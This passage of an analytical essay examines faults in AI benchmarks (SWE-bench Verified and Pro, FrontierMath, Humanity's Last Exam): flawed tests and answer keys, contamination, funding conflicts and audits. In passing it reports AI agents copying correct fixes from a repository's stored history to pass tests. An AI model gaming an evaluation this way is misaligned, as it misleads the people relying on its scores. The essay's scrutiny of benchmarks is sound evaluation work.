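3. Reviewers rated two things from 0 to 3: how underspecified the issue was, and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long a programmer would need for the fix, and could flag any other major fault.
4. OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings. A single 2 or 3 on either question removed the item, as did any other major fault.
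5. From the remaining items, OpenAI took as many as it could that needed more than an hour's work, then filled the set up to 500 at random.

The reviewers flagged 38.3 percent of items for unclear issue descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. OpenAI rejected 68.3 percent of the items overall. About 540 remained, so the 500 in SWE-bench Verified are nearly all of the items that passed.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on SWE-bench to 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Easier items could explain part of the rise, so OpenAI also compared scores on items estimated to take a similar time to fix. Scores rose within those groups too, most clearly among the quicker fixes. This is decent evidence that the reviewers had removed faulty items and not just difficult ones.

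By removing unclear items, OpenAI made the answer key sounder but narrowed the kind of work that the benchmark covers. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that clear issues with only one reasonable solution are unusual in a programmer's work. Around 90 percent of the 500 tasks take less than an hour, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

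Others accepted the name "Verified" without question. The *SWE-bench Verified* page on Princeton HAL's public leaderboard describes every item as reviewed by engineers and found "non-problematic".

### What the check had missed

By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the items. It took the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Whenever an engineer reported a fault, another team checked it.

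OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results as percentages of the 138. The other figures in the table are calculated from those percentages.

| Fault | Items | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the code that the issue doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check for functions that the issue doesn't ask for | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
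| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

OpenAI describes all 82 tasks in its summary as having tests that reject correct solutions, but it puts seven of them in a mixed category in its detailed breakdown. The other 75 make up 15 percent of the whole set.

An item from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, shows the first kind of fault. The task is to produce diagrams that take account of type labels in the code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the original programmer wrote but which does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a function of another name fails before the tests start. An item from sympy, a mathematics library, shows the second kind. The original pull request fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the model is told about only one.

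OpenAI's audit covered only 138 of the benchmark's 500 items, so it doesn't support the claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* that at least 59.4 percent of the benchmark's tests, or 297 items, were flawed. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model kept failing them. Models fail items that are faulty as well as items that are hard, so a set chosen this way contains more faulty items than a random sample would. o3 consistently passed the tests on the other 362, which shows that at least one solution to each can pass.

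Some of the 362 may be faulty in other ways. Their tests may be so loose that wrong solutions pass, or o3 may have remembered the original fix. So if OpenAI's engineers judged correctly, at least about 16 percent of the whole set is faulty.

### Remembering the fix

If the 82 faulty items are impossible to solve without guessing or remembering the missing details, a model that did neither could solve at most the other 418, or 83.6 percent. The best published score was already close to that. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a setting called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

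OpenAI then tested for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each item, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to see what they could reproduce from memory. All three reproduced an original fix or exact details of the problem for some items. GPT-5 could have revealed the answers while questioning them, so another model checked the strong cases for leaks. OpenAI published a handful of examples but not the share of the 500 items that each model could reproduce from memory, so the test shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores.

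Contamination distorts scores most on the faulty items. A model that reproduces the original fix from its training data will use the function name the tests expect and pass, while a model that works out its own solution may use a different name and fail.

Passing the tests is also a weaker sign of good work than it sounds. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the nonprofit METR paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI agents' solutions that had passed. The maintainers would not have merged many of them into the projects' code. Few benchmarks are compared with an outside criterion like this, but the study covers only 95 of the 500 issues, and maintainers can reject working code for its style.

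### SWE-bench Pro

In the same February announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. The benchmark has 1,865 items from 41 projects. Scale published 731 of them, held back 858, and took the other 276 from the private code of startups. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-Bench Pro* that its solutions average 107 lines across four files, while 161 of the 500 Verified items need a change of only one or two lines.

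Scale had people rewrite unclear items, which OpenAI had discarded. The writers added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where relevant, the names of the functions that the tests call. These additions should prevent faults like the one in the pylint item. Engineers ran the original fix against the tests several times and dropped items with unstable results. People then read every test meant to detect the fix and removed any that were irrelevant or too broad. The paper calls all the tasks "human-verified", but its description of this last step omits the number of readers per test and the share of tests they removed.

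To limit contamination, Scale chose open-source projects whose licences might deter companies from training on the code. This seems to have helped somewhat, since OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder cases of recall than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted the benchmark and shows the results on its public dashboard (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

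The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public items rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July 2026, the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

### How OpenAI audited Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a two-stage audit. First, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public items and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

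In one review, AI agents examined each item several times with access to the project's code, so they could run tests and check whether a programmer could have inferred a missing detail from nearby files. A researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken items (27.4 percent of the public set). In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each item and formed a view before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two.

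There are four kinds of faults: tests that are too strict, instructions that leave out something the tests require, tests that check too little, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites an item from the book catalogue OpenLibrary whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two.

This estimate refers to the whole public set, unlike the 59.4 percent, but it leaves out any faults in the 445 items that the filter passed, because they got no further review. In addition, the engineers saw only suspect items. If OpenAI had mixed in some that the filter had passed, it could have estimated how often the engineers call a sound item broken. OpenAI writes that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 suspect items, yet it counts only 249 as broken and doesn't explain the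 other 37.

The scores are a partial check on these figures. A model that scores 80.3 percent passes 587 of the 731 items. If 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' lower count, it passed at least 56. Loose tests explain some of these passes, since the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 items. Lucky guesses, remembered or copied fixes, or reviewers wrongly calling sound items broken must explain the rest. A model can score above 70 percent even if 30 percent of the items are broken, because many of the faults let incorrect solutions pass.

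OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. Artificial Analysis had already removed Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June because some models copied the correct fix from a project's stored history. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests, and its overall score rose from 65 to 76 when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro. There is no sign that OpenAI's interest shaped its findings, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit, and nobody appears to have done so.

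Scale doesn't seem to have replied in public either. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official page, still describes three stages of human checking and doesn't mention the audit. It lists most of the leading scores with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, which accounts for the limited number of items but not for broken ones.

### Why readers missed faults that models exposed

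Even with three reviewers per item, any of whom could veto it, many faulty items could pass because so many of the original items were bad. Suppose that 1,250 of the 1,699 were faulty and that each reviewer, working independently, noticed 60 percent of the faults. All three would miss a given fault 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of the time, so 80 faulty items would pass along with the 449 sound ones. The faulty items would then make up 15 percent of the benchmark, which can be too many to compare the best models. These inputs are invented, and real reviewers also reject some sound items, but the result is close to what OpenAI found in 2026.

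Overly strict tests are also hard for reviewers to notice. A reviewer has to think of a correct solution that the test would reject, but the original fix in front of them is one that passes. The reviewers were not necessarily experts in the projects, although OpenAI gave them time to get to know the code. When a model attempts the item, it produces alternative solutions. If one looks right but fails, an engineer can examine the test that rejected it.

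As models improved, the items they failed became much more likely to be faulty. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 items in August 2024. OpenAI later judged 82 items faulty, but even if GPT-4o failed all of them, they made up only a quarter of its failures. Someone checking those failures would have spent most of the time on items that were merely hard. The same 82 items made up 59 percent of the 138 that o3 failed to solve consistently.

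Because this method looks only at failures, it finds tests that reject good work but misses tests that accept bad work, since models pass those. The July audit partly corrected for this by including models' attempts and looking for low coverage. Even in that audit, the engineers picked low coverage as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did (9.4 percent of the benchmark against 4.1 percent).

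### Outsiders who had noticed earlier

Outsiders had pointed out faults in all three benchmarks before OpenAI acted on them. In the acknowledgements for Verified, OpenAI thanks Tao Lin, "who initially pointed out many of these issues" in SWE-bench, so one person's informal report came before OpenAI hired 93 reviewers.

Brand and Denain published their check of Verified in June 2025, eight months before OpenAI's audit. They found 85 items that none of five leading systems could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the whole set was faulty. They deliberately applied a strict standard to get an upper bound, yet their estimate was still well below OpenAI's 16 percent. The two teams looked at different failures and had to judge what a programmer could reasonably infer, so the gap suggests that any such count is uncertain. Brand and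 Denain also cite earlier academic work by Wang and colleagues, who found that some solutions that pass the benchmark's tests break other parts of the project.

Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now carries the label "Flawed" but gives no date or reason for it. Epoch AI was already using the label in spring 2026. The page still gives the old error estimate of 5 to 10 percent, so the label doesn't seem to rest on a new count. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 items because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. For a time, some developers also left out items they couldn't run. OpenAI, for example, used 477 items for GPT-5.

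The warning about Pro came quickest, in a LessWrong forum post published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen items, done using Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested change. One item was about letting users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another, from the software tool flipt, contained a test that passes only if the "is not one of" comparison gives the wrong answer, because the original programmers had made that mistake and fixed it later. The audit relied heavily on a model's reading of the code, so it needed confirmation. OpenAI took more than four months to withdraw its recommendation.

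A public comment period on Verified in August 2024 might have caught the plainest mismatches, such as the function name in the pylint item, especially if the projects' own maintainers had taken part. But commenters would not have had the strong models that later made faults easy to find. For Pro, those models existed and at least one outsider had used them, so the delay had more to do with whether outside reports got attention. Scale did maintain the benchmark. The news log in the code repository for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* shows that in February it removed some outdated tests, including ones that required the year to be 2025. But a commenter on the LessWrong post, who had audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24 percent of it unsolvable, reported this to the repository and got no reply.

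## FrontierMath: a private benchmark paid for by a developer

Anyone could read the items in SWE-bench Verified, and a few outsiders found faults in them. Epoch AI has published twelve of the several hundred advanced maths problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and keeps the rest secret to prevent contamination. Apart from Epoch's staff and the mathematicians it hired, only people at OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, could check most of the secret problems.

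### How Epoch made the problems

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first version, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *FrontierMath*, the launch announcement of 8 November (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), set out the rules for problems. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number or a matrix, and that a model had less than a 1 percent chance of guessing. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

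During a test, the model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. None of the six leading models that Epoch tested in 2024 solved more than 2 percent of the problems.

Tiers 1 to 3 have 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems.

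Because the program checks only the final answer, a model can get credit for a problem without doing the maths the problem's author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the work.

To estimate how many faulty problems the reviewers had missed, Epoch gave a random subsample to a second set of reviewers, who found errors in about 1 in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this error rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks, and promised more expert review and larger bounties for reporting errors.

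### The funding dispute

OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and asked for it before the November launch. It got permission only shortly before 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a FrontierMath score of about 25 percent. That day Epoch added a line to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

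Early in 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many contributors had not known who was paying for the benchmark. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email, so they had reason to think no AI company would see their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had the statements and solutions of all the problems except a planned holdout of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch admitted it had not done so systematically.

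The critics objected on grounds of consent, because some contributors might have refused to work for OpenAI, or might have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous capabilities. They also questioned the benchmark's validity. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and even without training on them, a developer with access can run each experimental model on the benchmark and keep whichever changes raise the score. Rivals who have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model can't do that.

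Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied in the comments that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He argued that AI companies benefit from having an uncontaminated test, and pointed to the holdout as a safeguard. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still building the holdout. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's o3 score, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all", a claim outsiders cannot check.

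### Whether access raised scores

Epoch's own tests gave lower scores than OpenAI's. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that the o3 result Epoch published in April was below the 25 percent OpenAI had claimed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the smaller o3-mini scored 32 percent in OpenAI's tests and 11 percent in Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Any of these could explain the gap even if OpenAI did not train on the answers, so the gap is better evidence that independent testing is needed than that OpenAI cheated.

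The holdout gives a more direct test. If seeing the solutions helped, OpenAI's models should do better on problems whose solutions the company has. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but had never received the other 20. The table combines results from Epoch's posts on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 Pro (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*).

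| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch took the GPT-5.2 Pro result to show "no evidence of over-fitting". That is fair, but the models most likely did better because the unseen problems are easier, and this could hide a real advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen.

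On Tiers 1 to 3, the 10-point difference is in the direction the critics would expect, but Epoch found that it was not statistically significant. With only 53 held-back solutions, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the data are consistent with both no advantage and a large one. OpenAI also had the statements of those 53 problems, so this comparison can detect a benefit from seeing the solutions but not from knowing the questions.

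Other companies' models would be a useful control group. If they show the same gaps between the two sets of problems, the gaps come from difficulty, not access. Epoch tests those models too, but its posts on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro give separate scores for the two sets only for OpenAI's models.

A developer can get a high score without access to the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a Google system solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, a record at the time. Epoch entered the problems itself, and Google's developers never saw them. However, the system had no limit on computing, unlike the models in Epoch's usual tests. There is no public evidence that access raised OpenAI's scores, but the tests so far could easily have missed a moderate effect.

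### Errors in 42 percent of the problems

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were right. People then checked the problems, and Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. The counts below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

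| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The changelog doesn't say how many corrections changed an answer rather than fixing an ambiguous statement or a bug in the program that checks answers. Older results suggest that many of the faults did not stop a model from scoring. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once, which left 125 unsolved. Version 2 corrected or removed 128 problems in those tiers. If every fault had made a problem impossible to get right, almost all the unsolved problems would have been faulty rather than just hard. More likely, models often read a badly worded problem the way its author meant it.

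Scores rose across the board after the correction and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. The rise is hard to interpret because, if the review started from models' failures, as OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified did, it would mostly have found errors that had lowered models' scores.

The correction mattered most for the highest-scoring models. On the old Tier 4, each wrong answer key would have lowered a perfect model's score by about two points. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing company's blog post, reports 88 percent for Claude Fable 5 on the corrected Tier 4. In September, less than three months after the correction, OpenAI reported 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which works out at 40 of the 41 private problems.

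### Why the launch estimate was so low

At launch, Epoch estimated that about 5 percent of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the launch figure as 7 percent. It reports known uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of problems, but assumes an error rate of 10 percent to be safe. All of these figures are far below 42 percent.

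An unlucky subsample cannot explain this. If 42 percent of problems were faulty and the second reviewers caught every fault, the chance of finding no more than one in a sample of 20 would be about 3 in 10,000. A larger sample would make such a low rate even less likely. Epoch may have counted faults in 2026 that it considered too minor to count in 2024, and the benchmark grew in between. But even the May notice referred to fatal errors in about a third of problems. If the rate was roughly the same in 2024, the second reviewers caught about one in seven of the problems with fatal errors.

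The reviewers probably missed so much because, like SWE-bench's reviewers, they checked a given solution instead of working out their own. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and few reviewers can spare that much time.

Models can help reveal errors in problems, but in 2024 they failed on more than 98 percent of them, so a failure did not suggest that the problem was wrong. Failures became more informative as models improved. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems that had wrongly lowered several models' scores. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists similar individual repairs, including one to a misstated public problem that several models had answered correctly. Epoch started its full review only in 2026, although it could have learned much the same earlier by paying a few mathematicians to solve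 a random sample of problems without seeing the solutions.

The low estimate also led Epoch to misjudge what models could do. In October 2025 it guessed that the models of the time could solve at most 70 percent of the problems if they tried often enough. Of the remaining 30 percent, it attributed 10 points to errors and concluded that about 20 percent of the problems were probably out of reach. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors could account for the full 30 percent.

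### What privacy cost

Outsiders published an audit of SWE-bench Verified ten months after its release. FrontierMath had been out for 18 months when its own maker, Epoch, announced that a large share of its problems was faulty. The error bounties could do little to expose faults in the private problems, because hardly anyone who might want the money could see them. The problems were private partly to prevent contamination and partly because OpenAI owned them. OpenAI could have refused to let Epoch show the 300 problems to a panel of outside mathematicians.

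Privacy does not explain the whole delay. OpenAI also took 18 months to publish its own audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark anyone could download, and far fewer people can check a problem in algebraic geometry than can check Python code. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions whose makers invited the public to report errors, is a better test of what openness adds. The US government's held-out tests have the same problem as FrontierMath, since the public cannot check them for errors.

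Epoch could reduce this drawback by publishing the problems it removed in version 2, with OpenAI's permission where OpenAI owns them. Those problems no longer affect any score, and mathematicians could judge whether Epoch was right to call them faulty. Epoch could also publish a count of corrections by type, which would show users of the old scores how many points had depended on wrong answer keys, without disclosing any of the problems.

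### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch's newer benchmarks largely avoid the conflict between secrecy and outside checking because they use unsolved problems. There is no solution to leak, so Epoch can publish the questions.

The first was FrontierMath: Open Problems, a pilot of 14 problems that Epoch AI introduced in *FrontierMath*. The solution to each problem is hard to find but easy for a program to check. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry, which mathematicians have looked for without success. Schmidt Sciences supported the work with a grant. Epoch alone owns the benchmark and sells access to the checking programs to any buyer on the same terms. So far only OpenAI has bought access. OpenAI may therefore still be able to practise more than its rivals, but this time the arrangement is public and the others can buy the same access.

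Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch removed two of these problems in July 2026 because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. Epoch also estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems have no solution in the required form, so a model's failure to solve one may not reflect a lack of ability.

FrontierMath Erdős, released on 1 September 2026, uses formal proof instead. Its 68 conjectures come from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, which collects the questions posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 that remained open. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. A separate program checks that the proof is of exactly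 the right statement and uses only the permitted axioms.

This method needs no answer key, so it avoids the answer-key errors that may have affected much of the original FrontierMath. Lucky guesses also earn no credit. Test items can include false conjectures, because the checker can verify a disproof as well as a proof.

A conjecture can still be mistranslated into Lean, in which case a model may prove something easier than what Erdős asked. Volunteers and Google DeepMind staff had already translated 50 of the 68 conjectures in an open project. Epoch had AI translate the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain. Outsiders can help because all 68 statements are public, and anyone who knows Lean can compare them with the originals.

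The problems cover a narrower range of mathematics than the original benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection "very personal and subjective", and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum). Three of the 68 conjectures are the three possible answers to one question about colouring the plane. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could earn three points.

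The score also mixes mathematical ability with skill at writing Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in May, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. This is weak evidence for ranking the models, because two equally good models that solved two problems between them would split them two to nil half the time. But Astra solved its two problems reliably, succeeding in all ten attempts at them, including extra ones outside the benchmark's rules. Each proof is also a new mathematical result.

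As people solve the problems, contamination returns because the solutions can enter training data. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Epoch plans to compare later models on the problems still open when their training data ended. The solved problems are probably the easier ones, so the test will get harder as it shrinks, and most models already score zero.

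## Humanity's Last Exam: open submission and public error reports

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was far more open than the original FrontierMath. Anyone could submit questions, almost any adult could report errors for a reward, and anyone can read the questions and answers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the exam in January 2025, when leading models were scoring above 90 percent on older academic tests such as MMLU. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

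### The open call

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question got in could also become a co-author of the paper. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the steps:

1. A contributor entered a question with its answer and an explanation. A program gave the question to several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, and used GPT-4o to compare their answers with the contributor's.
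2. If the question needed an exact answer, every model had to fail. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might be luck. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees read these questions and suggested changes. Each question got one to three reviews.
4. The organisers and a group of especially thorough reviewers chose the final questions.

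*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that about 6,000 candidate questions reached the last step. The contributors were nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Maths makes up 41 percent of the exam and engineering 4 percent. The organisers wanted to emphasise maths, but the balance of subjects in an open call also depends on who contributes.

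The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes. They told reviewers to check whether the answer made sense, but let them skip this if they lacked the background or would need more than five minutes to solve the question. The grades, from 0 to 5, were defined by how difficult, original and well made a question was, and only the description of a separate "unsure" mark mentioned doubt about the answer. A reviewer could therefore give a question full marks without knowing whether its answer was right.

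### How the filter concentrated wrong answers

The filter was meant to keep hard questions, but it also kept questions with wrong answer keys. If the contributor's answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the filter records a failure and keeps the question. It rejects such a question only if a model makes the same mistake as the contributor.

Suppose people submit 10,000 questions and 5 percent of them have wrong keys. The models "fail" practically all of those 500. They also fail 20 percent of the 9,500 sound questions, which is 1,900. The filter then passes 2,400 questions, of which 500, or 21 percent, have wrong keys. In general, if e is the share of wrong keys among submissions and f is the share of sound questions that the models fail, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

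e / (e + (1 − e)f)

The better the models, the smaller f becomes and the worse the problem gets:

| Share of sound questions that the models fail | Share of wrong keys after the filter, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |

In the 20 percent case, reviewers would have to catch 400 of the 500 wrong keys to get back to the original 5 percent, assuming they rejected no sound questions. That would be difficult in a five-minute review.

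Nobody knows how many of the real submissions had wrong answer keys. The filter passed only about 19 percent of attempts, so if 5 percent of attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would have made up 27 percent of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The number of attempts includes repeated tries at the same question. The organisers encouraged contributors to change a question if a model had reached the right answer by bad reasoning, for instance by adding answer choices. Someone who keeps changing a question until the models fail may end up with a harder question, or with one whose key is no longer correct.

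In Humanity's Last Exam, models' failure on a question was grounds for including it and considering it for a prize. Engineers at OpenAI later treated models' failures on SWE-bench Verified as a reason to look for faults in that benchmark.

The filter also accounts for some of the gap in scores between the models used in it and later models. GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0 percent, partly because the organisers had removed questions that these models could answer. o3-mini, which was not part of the filter, scored 13.4 percent on the text-only questions.

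### Paying for error reports

The organisers knew that five-minute reviews would miss errors. In February 2025 they expanded their feedback scheme into a "bug bounty", which paid outsiders for finding serious mistakes. The bounty closed on 21 March, after seven weeks at most.

Under Scale AI's terms, participants had to report errors through a private form, and anyone who posted an error publicly was disqualified. The organisers alone decided whether a report was valid and how much it was worth, and they guaranteed no payment. If several people found the same error, only the first could claim a reward. Typos didn't count, and staff of the two organisations could not take part. The ban on public posting was meant to protect the benchmark's integrity, but it could do little because the exam was already public. The ban also stopped participants from openly discussing whether an answer was wrong,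 which would have been useful for questions that few people understand.

The organisers promised to publish a list of the reports under review and those that earned a reward. Neither the terms nor the later change log includes the number of reports or the share that proved correct. But according to the change log, on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the organisers removed every error that participants had correctly flagged.

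The size of the exam gives only a rough idea of how many questions were removed as errors. Scale AI announced 3,000 questions at launch, a later preview version had 2,700 public questions, and the final version of 3 April 2025 has 2,500. Between the last two versions, the organisers removed confirmed errors, along with questions that a model could answer only by searching the web and that people then found easily online. They also added replacements from a reserve pool. They must have removed at least 200 questions, but any number of those could have been searchable rather than wrong.

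Scale Labs notes that models scored about the same on the final version as on the previous one. This is weak evidence about how many errors the organisers removed, because scores were low. If a model gets 270 of 2,700 questions right, removing 100 that it could never get right raises its score from 10.0 to 10.4 percent. For a model that gets half the questions right, the same removal raises the score by almost two points.

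### What the bounty left behind

About four months after the bounty closed, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used its own agent, Crow, and independent experts to check the answers to the 321 text-only questions in those subjects against published research. Peer-reviewed papers contradicted around 30 percent of the answers and supported around 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure of 29 percent, which would be about 93 questions. FutureHouse blamed the incentives the organisers had used to collect questions.

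The organisers' own figures are lower. Before release, they had experts audit 300 questions, removed or revised questions with faults like those the experts found, and then audited another 300. From this, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the public answers. After the FutureHouse audit, they ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18 percent.

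Much of the gap between 18 and 29 percent comes from the rule for counting an error. The organisers used several reviewers per question and let the question's author reply. If one expert's dissent had been enough to count as an error, their figure would have been 25 percent. In an example from Phan and colleagues, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted, which is a good reason to use more than one reviewer. But the authors who replied were also defending questions that had earned them co-authorship and possibly money.

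The two sides also disagreed about what makes an answer right. The organisers say that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. They also deliberately accepted questions based on contributors' own unpublished experiments, and an audit that relies on published papers may count correct answers to these questions as errors. But if only one laboratory knows the answer, a model that gives the answer best supported by published evidence will lose the point, so the question is a poor test of expertise even if the answer key is correct.

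Both sides had an interest in the result, since the organisers were defending their benchmark and FutureHouse was promoting its agent. But even by the organisers' count, nearly a fifth of the answers in these subjects were in dispute after the bounty ended.

Openness helped here. Outsiders published their audit six months after the exam came out, while Epoch AI took 18 months to announce the errors in the private FrontierMath problems. But the most informative criticism came from outside the official scheme. FutureHouse chose its own questions and method and published the result, and the organisers then did a new review and promised a regularly updated version of the exam.

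### A second check of all 2,500 questions

A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba went through the entire exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted the questions into three groups:

- 668 were sound as they stood.
- 1,143 had faults that the team corrected.
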